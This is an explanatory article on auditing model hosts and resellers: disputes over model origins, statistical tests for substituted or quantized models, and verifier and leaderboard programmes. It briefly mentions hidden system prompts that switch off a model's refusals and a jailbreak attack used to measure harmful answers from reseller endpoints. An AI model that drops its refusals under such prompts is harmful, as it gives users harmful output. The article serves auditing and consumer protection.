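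Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge, saying it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had labelled as the licences required. Developers defending Pangu argued that HonestAGI's method found strong similarities between other models that nobody thought were related. A few days later, an anonymous writer claiming to work on Pangu alleged that parts of the team had copied rival models.

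A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but weaker evidence than the p-values above. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and models of similar design may well have similar curves, which is presumably why even unrelated models score well above zero. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* also argues that the method must be robust because the pattern survived Pangu's reported training on 15 trillion tokens, but this assumes that Pangu was copied from another model, which is what the method was supposed to prove.

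The group's analysis later disappeared from the web, and the dispute faded without an agreed finding. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the analysis, and they built their tool partly in response.

### South Korea's home-grown models

South Korea's dispute ended with a decision because the government was funding the work. Its science ministry had chosen five teams to build national AI models and required them to do so independently. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that one of these models, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, which adjust the strength of signals between layers.

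Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is misleading for these weights because they usually start at 1 and may stay fairly close to it, so two unrelated models can look almost identical. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99, although one is above 1 exactly where the other is below 1. Their correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each list's average, is −1.

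Upstage invited critics to a public session in Seoul the next day, where it showed its training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ko apologised on 3 January for making the accusation without enough verification. Such logs are better evidence of training from scratch than any comparison with known models, because they can show the model starting out random and gradually improving.

Another team, Naver Cloud, faced a similar charge over the part of its model that processes images. The reported similarity to a component of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was again about 0.99, and Naver confirmed that it had used that component. It called this a sensible engineering choice and said it had developed the core of the model itself. Critics also pointed to similarities between SK Telecom's model and China's DeepSeek, but these were in the code for running the model, and SK Telecom said it had trained the weights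 from scratch.

On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement. It also dropped NC AI for scoring too low in the overall evaluation, while Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research went through. Naver had never disputed using Alibaba's component. The disagreement was over whether a model with a borrowed part still counts as home-grown, which the ministry had to settle by interpreting its own rules.

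## Testing a remote model by its answers

Upstage could answer its critics by opening its training logs, but if the hospital rents Alder-70B, it gets only the endpoint's replies. It can compare these replies with those of a copy it trusts, and researchers have developed several ways to tell a real difference from chance. These tests help check the "served" line of the claim sheet.

### Asking the model its name

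The simplest test is to ask the endpoint which model it is. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. A wrong answer doesn't mean that the host has substituted another model, because a language model can't look up its own file name. It answers from its training text, which may include many conversations with other chatbots, and from the host's system prompt. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) described the same confusion and related mistakes, such as giving users a link to another company's API.

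A correct answer is hardly better evidence. A host can write "You are Alder-70B" into the system prompt of any model, and a heavily quantized copy of Alder-70B would probably give the right name even without that prompt.

### Model Equality Testing

A better test looks at how the model answers in general. Two different answers to one prompt prove nothing, because answers vary by chance, but each model has its own probabilities for each token, and these show up over many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test with a false-alarm rate that the tester chooses in advance. The hospital would use it like this:

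1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Send each prompt to the endpoint ten times, with the temperature at 1, and stop each answer after 50 tokens. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and at 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are.
3. Do the same with a trusted copy of the model.
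4. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
5. Calculate how easily chance could have produced the result.

The hospital needs the maker's weights and processors with more than 140 gigabytes of memory to run the trusted copy, but only during the test. It could also use its own anonymised notes as prompts, since the method works for any task.

The fourth step uses a formula called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

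MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

P is the trusted copy and Q is the endpoint. The answers y and y′ come from P, and z and z′ come from Q. The function k scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and E is the average over all such pairs. If P and Q are the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the formula gives roughly zero.

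The best similarity measure k that Gao and colleagues tried counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Counting only identical answers works badly, because a small sample of long answers may not contain an identical pair.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter word. The trusted copy answers "cat", "cat" and "cot", and the endpoint answers "dig", "dig" and "dog". Each pair of answers scores one point for every position where the letters match. The trusted copy's three pairs score 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.33, and the endpoint's pairs have the same average. Of the nine mixed pairs, only "cot" and "dog" score a point, so their average is 0.11. The MMD is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 0.11, or 4.44.

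A permutation test shows whether 4.44 is large. The tester pools all six answers, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and calculates the MMD each time. If the source of an answer made no difference, the MMD of the real grouping would usually be similar to the others. Of the 20 groupings, only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped reach 4.44, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Testers usually want a value below 0.05 or 0.01, so six answers are too few, however different they look. With 250 answers from each source, there are too many groupings to list, so the computer tries a random selection.

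The power of a test is how often it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured it on models they had altered, either by storing the weights with fewer bits or adding a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). With ten answers per prompt and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few customers would mind that difference.

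The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 new examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Complete swaps were the easiest to detect. The test caught all of them except some between two Llama models, where it had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a swap.

### Eleven endpoints out of 31

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. They failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, so that ordinary rounding would not count against it. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required a difference in at least half. Auditing an endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

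Eleven endpoints failed. Four belonged to Perplexity, three to Amazon, two to Groq and one each to Fireworks and Replicate. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that none of the companies saw the work before its release.

Some of the differences were large. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Perplexity's answers suggest a difference in sampling settings rather than a swapped model. Asked three times to continue a reference to a book, its endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's weights gave varying answers. Gao and colleagues infer that the endpoint's answers were less random than they should have been. A host running the genuine weights could produce this result by using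 a lower temperature than requested.

A failed test shows that the answers differ from the trusted copy's, but not why. The host may have quantized the model, added a system prompt or made a mistake. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, give the example of a Mistral model on Hugging Face's own inference service. The MMD test flagged it every time because of a formatting difference, not fraud. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21 per cent of the time.

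Passing these tests doesn't prove that a remote model's weights are identical to the original's. Only two of the nine companies in the 2024 audit disclosed a change that could affect the answers. One of them, Together, said it quantized models, yet it passed every test.

The size of the difference is also only a rough guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained about 39 per cent of the variation in the differences between the endpoints' accuracy. A hospital whose host fails the test should ask for an explanation and repeat its own 500-letter test before cancelling the contract.

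### Hosts that substitute quietly

Gao and colleagues mostly tested endpoints that treated every request the same way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well such methods work against a host that wants to save money undetected.

One method trains a classifier to recognise a model from its writing. It can separate quite different models, but its accuracy in telling a model from its quantized copy was close to 50 per cent, no better than chance. The MMD test lost much of its power when the host substituted only some of the answers, because the genuine ones diluted the evidence.

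Some APIs return log probabilities with the answer. These numbers represent how likely the model calculates each possible next token to be, and they contain more information than the text alone. A substituted model would give different numbers, but the genuine model can too if it runs on another type of processor or with other serving software. A tester therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a subtle substitution can fall within that tolerance.

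Cai and colleagues conclude that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend processors that can prove what they are running. A host that recognises test queries can defeat a fixed test by sending those queries to the genuine model. According to *Trust from afar*, no statistical test can rule this out on its own.

For this reason, a pass isn't proof. Testing can still be useful, because many of the problems the hospital might find, such as a wrong setting or an undisclosed 4-bit copy, don't involve anyone trying to evade a test. Newer methods also address some of the weaknesses that Cai and colleagues identified.

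### One answer to each question

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu, Ye and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, so it can use ordinary questions. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times.

The tester scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. The tester then records where the endpoint's score falls among the scores of the trusted copy's 100 answers, as a number from 0 to 1. If the endpoint runs the same model as the trusted copy, this number is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

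To check whether the numbers are evenly spread, the tester sorts them from r₁ to rₙ and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four prompts, a perfectly even spread is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which gives ω² = 0.02. If the endpoint's answers are all more unexpected than usual and land at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is 0.78. Chance alone produces a value above about 0.45 only one time in twenty.

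Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 requests. They varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's statistical power over that range.

| What the host serves instead | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
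| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 5% | 4% |

The rank test did better on most 4-bit copies and at detecting hidden system prompts that switch off a model's refusals. But a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags the genuine model 5 per cent of the time, so if its power is also 5 per cent, it flags an altered model no more often than the genuine one.

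That matters to the hospital, which was worried about 8-bit copies. Gao and colleagues had more success with such copies, but they used 250 answers, allowed longer ones and set a higher temperature. The hospital should therefore pay for a larger test.

### Random numbers that aren't random

People who can't run a trusted copy of the model need a cheaper test. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used ten such tasks, including naming a random animal and tossing a coin, in each of four languages. A model's behavioural fingerprint is how often it gives each answer to these 40 questions.

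Bruckner compares fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

Here m is the average of the distributions p and q, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Suppose one model always answers 42, while another answers 42 half the time and 47 otherwise. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. In the average distribution, 42 has a probability of three quarters and 47 of one quarter, which gives an entropy of 0.81. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.81 gives a divergence of 0.31.

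In July 2026, Bruckner collected fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, at a total cost of about $34. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 per cent of different ones. With only eight of the 40 questions, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6 per cent.

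Those rates are probably too optimistic for checking a host. For the genuine cases, Bruckner compared two halves of the same collection, so both came from much the same mix of hosts. Their median divergence was 0.140, compared with 0.227 for the same model on two different hosts and 0.463 for two different models. A threshold low enough to catch most substitutions will therefore also reject some honest hosts.

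In 10 of 34 comparisons, two hosts serving the same model differed by more than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is much further apart, so Bruckner exaggerates in saying that these hosts differed more than two distinct models typically do. The most extreme case, a divergence of 0.716 between Llama-3.2-3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail, is more troubling because it is far above the median for different models. Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, and notes that updated weights, permitted quantization and caching can all cause differences.

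The fingerprints can also raise questions about a model's origin. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own, but the model's fingerprint was as close to that of an open-weight Qwen model as fingerprints from two samples of one model usually are to each other. That is a good reason to ask Writer where the model came from, though similar answers don't establish how it was made.

The fingerprint depends on a direct answer, a limitation that is likely to become more important. Bruckner therefore left out models that always reason at length before answering, as well as endpoints that ignored a request to switch reasoning off.

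### Which email service does the model choose?

Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. Some agent services return only the model's choice of tool, with no text for a tester to compare. In *AgentProv* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues use that choice as a fingerprint. They give the model a neutral task, such as sending an email, and several tools that would do it equally well. They shuffle the order of the tools each time and keep the descriptions similar in length, so that neither affects the choice.

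A full test sends 50 requests for each of 20 tasks and costs less than a dollar. The tester adds up the squared differences between how often the endpoint and the trusted copy choose each tool, then uses a permutation test as before. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models that Wang and colleagues tried, but so did Model Equality Testing and the rank test.

The three tests gave different results when only the system prompt changed. Wang and colleagues tried three system prompts on each of five small models: a single blank space, a short standard sentence and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 1 of the 15 cases, the rank test in 8 and Model Equality Testing in 10. Model Equality Testing made this error for three of the five models when the prompt was just the blank space.

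Even if the 15 cases were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1 to about 32 per cent. All five models had fewer than 2 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the customer wants to know. A hidden system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but it is part of what the host serves. The hospital would want to know if its host had told the model to be cheerful and brief, so it would need a test that detects such a change.

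A simpler check is to compare the number of input tokens a customer sent with the number it was charged for, which many APIs report. If the number charged is always higher, the host has probably added a prompt. Wang and colleagues found such a surplus at five of nine endpoints on OpenRouter. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected one.

But Model Equality Testing also rejected three of the other four, so hidden prompts can't explain all its rejections. It accepted one of the nine endpoints, while the rank test accepted two and AgentProv accepted seven. Nobody outside the hosts knows what the nine were running, so these results don't show which test was right.

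### What an accusation is worth

Suppose a regulator tests 100 endpoints and catches all 10 that substitute another model. The other 90 run the right model, but every host adds a system prompt. The false-alarm rates that Wang and colleagues measured would produce very different lists of flagged endpoints.

| | AgentProv | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 67% |
| Substituting endpoints flagged | 10 | 10 |
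| Honest endpoints flagged | about 6 | about 60 |
| Total flagged | about 16 | about 70 |
| Share of flagged endpoints that substitute | about 6 in 10 | 1 in 7 |

Both tests detect every cheat, but if a regulator fined everyone on the second list, six out of seven of those fined would be innocent. Even with AgentProv, more than a third of those accused would be innocent.

The result depends on how many honest hosts add a prompt. If only 40 of the 90 do, and neither test flags the other 50, Model Equality Testing flags about 37 endpoints and AgentProv about 13. The result also depends on how common substitution is. If only one endpoint in 100 were substituting, about seven of the eight endpoints AgentProv flags would be honest.

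Repeating the test wouldn't clear an honest host, because its system prompt would still be there. The regulator should ask the host for the prompt, add it to the trusted copy and test again. If the difference disappears, the prompt was probably the cause. If it remains, the host still has to explain it.

### Catching one substituted answer in ten

A careful cheat might substitute another model's answers only some of the time, and AgentProv can miss this. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o's tool choices with those of the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the test failed to detect the substitution once GPT-4o handled half the requests.

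Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test for this case in October. They reason that an honest host's settings affect all its answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most answers untouched and makes a few of them very odd. Their method therefore examines each answer separately. The tester runs it through the trusted copy and calculates

z = (S − H)/σ

where S is how surprising the answer is to someone who knows the trusted copy's probabilities, H is how surprising its own answers would be on average, and σ is the standard deviation. An answer with S = 162, H = 120 and σ = 12 has a z of 3.5. The test counts how many answers score above 3.

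Before counting high scores, the tester finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This keeps the test from failing a host merely for using a different temperature. The tester also runs the trusted copy with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, including system prompts, and counts the high scores each produces. The threshold is high enough to keep false alarms at or below 5 per cent for every combination. In one experiment, it allowed seven high-scoring answers out of 200.

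Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check of their settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9 per cent. They also simulated hosts that used a substitute model for 10 per cent of their answers. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69 per cent of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings. Each test took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor and cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

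Mei and colleagues also adjusted Model Equality Testing and the rank test to tolerate the same legitimate settings. After that, neither test detected any of the 10 per cent substitutions that the researchers tried. Model Equality Testing had only two answers per prompt in the main comparison, but it did no better in a separate run with ten.

API-TAIL also misses some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, the test caught at most 7 per cent of cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. When another company served that older version, the test caught nearly all cases with the same share substituted. Several endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights also passed almost every time on short answers. The hospital could use API-TAIL to look for answers from another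 model, but not to confirm how many bits the weights use.

For customers who have found substitution, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that estimates how much of their traffic was affected, which would help in working out a refund.

### Closed models

All the comparisons above need a trusted copy. For Alder-70B, the hospital can use the signed weights. For a closed model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, the only reference is the maker's own endpoint.

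Comparing a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint is enough to check the reseller. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints and found no difference in any of them. Auditors can check unofficial resellers in the same way.

Comparing a reseller's answers with those from the maker's own endpoint doesn't help a customer who doubts the maker. If OpenAI served a cheaper version of a model on its own endpoint, an honest reseller would pass on the same version and the answers would match. A customer can save a set of answers on the day it signs the contract and compare later answers with them, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This may reveal a change, but only one made after that day.

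Customers who use models that reason before answering may pay for reasoning they never see. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026) proposes a way to audit, without a reference copy, how much effort a service put into its answers. A customer who received the right amount of reasoning would still have to take the maker's word for which weights produced it.

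## Who tests hosts and resellers, and what they found

Few customers will run a permutation test on their host, but they can read other people's results. Academics, model makers, commercial test sites and routers such as OpenRouter all check endpoints and publish at least some of what they find. They test for different reasons and disagree about what a host should be compared with.

### Seventeen resellers in 187 papers

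Makers of closed models don't sell access everywhere. OpenAI's API, for instance, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, so unofficial resellers sell access there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a service a shadow API if it gets around the maker's regional limits, uses its own account with the maker and doesn't document where it sends requests. OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure don't count, because they disclose their sources.

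The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, looked for shadow APIs in the code behind scientific papers. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, including 21 that called a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' addresses, which led to more papers and more resellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. In total, they found 17 resellers used in 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

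Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. They sent set questions to these 24 endpoints and used a fingerprinting tool to find the known model whose answers were closest to each endpoint's.

| Model sold | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
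| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As sold |
| GPT-5 mini | As sold | As sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold | As sold | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As sold | As sold | As sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As sold | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Three others matched the right one, but much less closely than the official API did. When the researchers tried the tool on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged those serving the right model 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11.

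Some of these cases look like cheating. Reseller H charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, and its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. But a reseller would normally lose money by serving GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5 mini. Five of the 11 mismatches were with a larger, newer or closely related model, which could mean a routing mistake or a tool that mistakes one related model for another.

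The two GLM-4-9B matches are also doubtful. On competition mathematics problems, those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A model with 9 billion weights would very probably do far worse, so the tool may just have returned the closest model on its list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that their term "deceptive model claim" doesn't establish the reseller's intent.

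### Right fingerprint, wrong answers

The largest fault appeared at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoint answered 83.82 per cent correctly, while the three resellers averaged about 37 per cent. The resellers also scored at least 40 points lower than Google's endpoint on a legal test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the genuine model but switched off or cut short its reasoning to save money.

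The three resellers each agreed with Google's endpoint on between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent of the medical questions. Their results would probably differ more if each had cut costs in its own way, so a shared supplier or a quirk in how they all handled the test's requests seems at least as likely as separate cost-cutting. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the discrepancy with Google's endpoint, whatever its cause.

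The audit also shows how a reseller can distort research without anyone noticing. Under one attack designed to get harmful answers, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety paper that tested the model through these resellers would have made it look safer than it was.

Price had no detectable relationship with lost accuracy across 24 endpoints, but that is too few to rule one out. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say it "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful. They are more careful about the other 14 resellers and do not extend their endpoint results to them.

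### How Moonshot grades its hosts

Makers of open-weight models have a commercial reason to test hosts, since users who get poor answers may blame the model. Moonshot AI found that Kimi K2, which it designed for agents, called tools much less reliably on some hosts than on Moonshot's own API. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from the official API.

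The verifier first checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. The score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (host's tool calls + official tool calls)

In one test of K2-0905, the official API called a tool on 1,274 requests, the tested system did so on 1,325, and both did on 1,086. The score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two totals, or 2,172/2,599, which is 83.6 per cent. That is close to the best anyone can expect, because the official API averaged only 84 per cent when Moonshot ran it again. Moonshot accepts scores above 80 per cent for this version and above 73 per cent for K2 Thinking, whose answers vary more.

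The verifier then counts how many of the host's tool calls are well formed, meaning that they have the fields and types of data the tool requires. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host | K2-0905: F1 | K2-0905: well formed | K2 Thinking: F1 | K2 Thinking: well formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | Pass | 100% | 72.2% (fail) | 96.5% |
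| AtlasCloud | Pass | 72.4% | Pass | 95.7% |
| Together | Pass | 72.0% | Pass | 84.6% |
| Groq | 69.5% (fail) | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% (fail) | 84.5% | Not listed | Not listed |

Nebius's endpoint was plainly faulty, making half as many tool calls as the official API. NovitaAI's K2 Thinking endpoint missed the threshold by less than a point, so another run might have reversed the result. NovitaAI and AtlasCloud also swapped places between the two models, which suggests that a host's good result with one model is weak evidence of how it will do with another.

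### From 218 tool calls to about 1,000

A host can score low even when it runs the genuine weights, so a low score does not prove that the weights were heavily quantized. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an example. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models, and one of its contributors used it to run the verifier on Moonshot's published K2-0905 weights. The vLLM copy made 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 for Moonshot's API.

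The engineer traced the failures to three faults:

1. The chat template needed an instruction to mark where the model's reply should begin. vLLM passes on only the options that a template openly declares, as a security measure, and this one was undeclared. The model therefore carried on the user's text instead of replying.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure that the template could not read, so stray code ended up in the prompt.
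3. The model sometimes labelled a call "search:2" when the official format required a prefix, and vLLM then threw the whole call away.

Moonshot corrected the template in its files on Hugging Face, which fixed most of the problem, and successful calls rose to about 1,000. The problem had come partly from Moonshot's own release, so a host that downloaded the earlier files and checked every hash would still have had it.

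About a quarter of the calls remained malformed, mainly because the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with its Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools listed, but vLLM had no equivalent. Four hosts in Moonshot's results for K2-0905 scored between 72 and 73 per cent for well-formed calls, close to vLLM's 76. They may simply have been running the published weights on standard software.

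### A maker that competes with the hosts it grades

Moonshot AI sells access to its own models, so any host that fails its test is a competitor. Its notice of new results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, also promotes Moonshot's API and cites an outside test in which that API brought "a major performance boost".

Several facts count against the suspicion that Moonshot rigs the results. The testing code and half the requests are public, so a host can repeat much of the test. EvalScope, an open-source testing tool, includes a separate version of the test called *K2 verifier*. Moonshot also gave some rivals perfect scores for well-formed calls and helped fix the software they use.

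The verifier also has a subtler bias, because it compares hosts with Moonshot's API, which includes the Enforcer and tidies up old tool-call labels before the model sees them. A host can therefore score badly even if it runs the released weights exactly as published. The results are probably reported honestly, but they measure how closely a host reproduces Moonshot's product. A customer who wants to know whether the host has the right weights needs another test.

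Moonshot has since released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It checks settings first because, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many complaints about low scores came from people using the wrong settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes the method. The tester asks the model to say "OK" and changes one setting, such as the temperature. A host passes if it accepts Moonshot's standard values and refuses others. A host that lets customers choose their own temperature therefore fails, although some customers would want that option.

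The tool then runs tests of image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test produces very long answers, which Moonshot AI says reveal damage from quantization that does not show up in short tests. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

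### New models and unfinished software

Early access is useful because hosts perform worst just after a release. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared the hosts that offered it. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, listed the scores. Six hosts scored 93.3 per cent, Amazon 83.3 and Microsoft's Azure 80. CompactifAI came last with 36.7 per cent, but it openly sells highly compressed versions of models.

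In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) reports for OpenRouter that the gap had narrowed considerably by September. Clark attributes this to the time hosts need to adapt their software to a new model.

The research group Epoch AI also found that hosts served a newer model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes answers that stopped early, length limits lower than advertised, and endpoints too busy to accept requests. On Amazon's service, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting did not reach Amazon correctly from OpenRouter. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so an overloaded host could score low even if its model was good. OpenRouter paid for the requests sent through its platform, and Epoch kept editorial control.

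### OpenRouter moves weak hosts down the list

A router can act on its test results because it decides which host receives each request. In October 2025 Clark announced that OpenRouter would test hosts soon after a new model's release, share the results with them privately, remove any host whose results fell outside an acceptable range, and restore it after it fixed the fault. Clark also wrote that OpenRouter did not believe any of its hosts had ever deliberately lowered quality.

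Five months later OpenRouter automated much of this for requests that involve tools. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes the system, which recalculates each host's standing about every five minutes from its speed, malformed tool calls and test scores, and moves outliers to the back of the queue. In the first two days, the share of GLM-5 requests with a tool-call error fell by 88 per cent. OpenRouter achieved this by sending requests to other hosts, so the drop doesn't show that the weak hosts had fixed anything.

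Oliva has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and blames most failures on the software that reads the calls, which agrees with vLLM's experience. This is less reassuring for the hospital, which worries about a rare misread dose. OpenRouter checks only the form of tool calls in live traffic, so it would count a correctly formatted call as valid even if the call ordered ten times the right dose.

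OpenRouter now publishes each host's tool-call error rate and scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science and one in which the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, a score counts as too low if it is more than two standard deviations below the median of the hosts' scores over roughly the first 21 days of testing a model.

This rule has two weaknesses. If testing starts soon after a model's release, OpenRouter sets the baseline in the weeks when hosts make the most mistakes and then freezes it, so a fault that most hosts shared in those weeks would become part of the standard. The test scores are also averages over 32 days, so they respond slowly to changes. If the threshold is 70 per cent and a host that has always scored 75 switches to a worse set-up that scores 60, its average stays above the threshold for ten days, assuming OpenRouter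 tests at a steady rate.

Publishing the scores hasn't removed the differences between hosts either. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) lists the scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash as they stood on 7 September 2026. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 90 per cent on science and 81 per cent on the airline test, while DigitalOcean's scored 75 and 58 per cent. Most hosts were 5 to 7 points below DeepSeek on the airline test. Moustafa, who runs an assistant that sends millions of messages through OpenRouter, advises customers to check the scores before trusting a host.

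OpenRouter needs hosts to supply models as well as customers to buy them, which may explain why it shows hosts their results before publishing full datasets. Clark nevertheless calls it neutral. Neither Clark nor Oliva says how OpenRouter makes money.

### Artificial Analysis runs its own copy

Artificial Analysis runs the official weights itself and uses that copy as its reference, instead of the references Moonshot and OpenRouter chose. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives each endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of the reference copy's. The three tests cover tool calls, hard academic questions and recall from very long documents.

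Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the hardware, software and launch settings for each reference copy, so others can try to reproduce it. For three of the six models, it also gives the exact revision of the weights on Hugging Face. The quality of the reference still depends on its set-up. The copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open needed a fix to the software that reads tool calls, and DeepSeek's own endpoint for an earlier model scored slightly higher than the reference.

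Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which has the latest results, found that 24 of 103 endpoints scored significantly below the reference. If every endpoint had been faithful, only two or three would have scored that low by chance. The margin of error on the overall score averages about 4 points either way, so an endpoint that loses 3 per cent of the model's accuracy would often pass.

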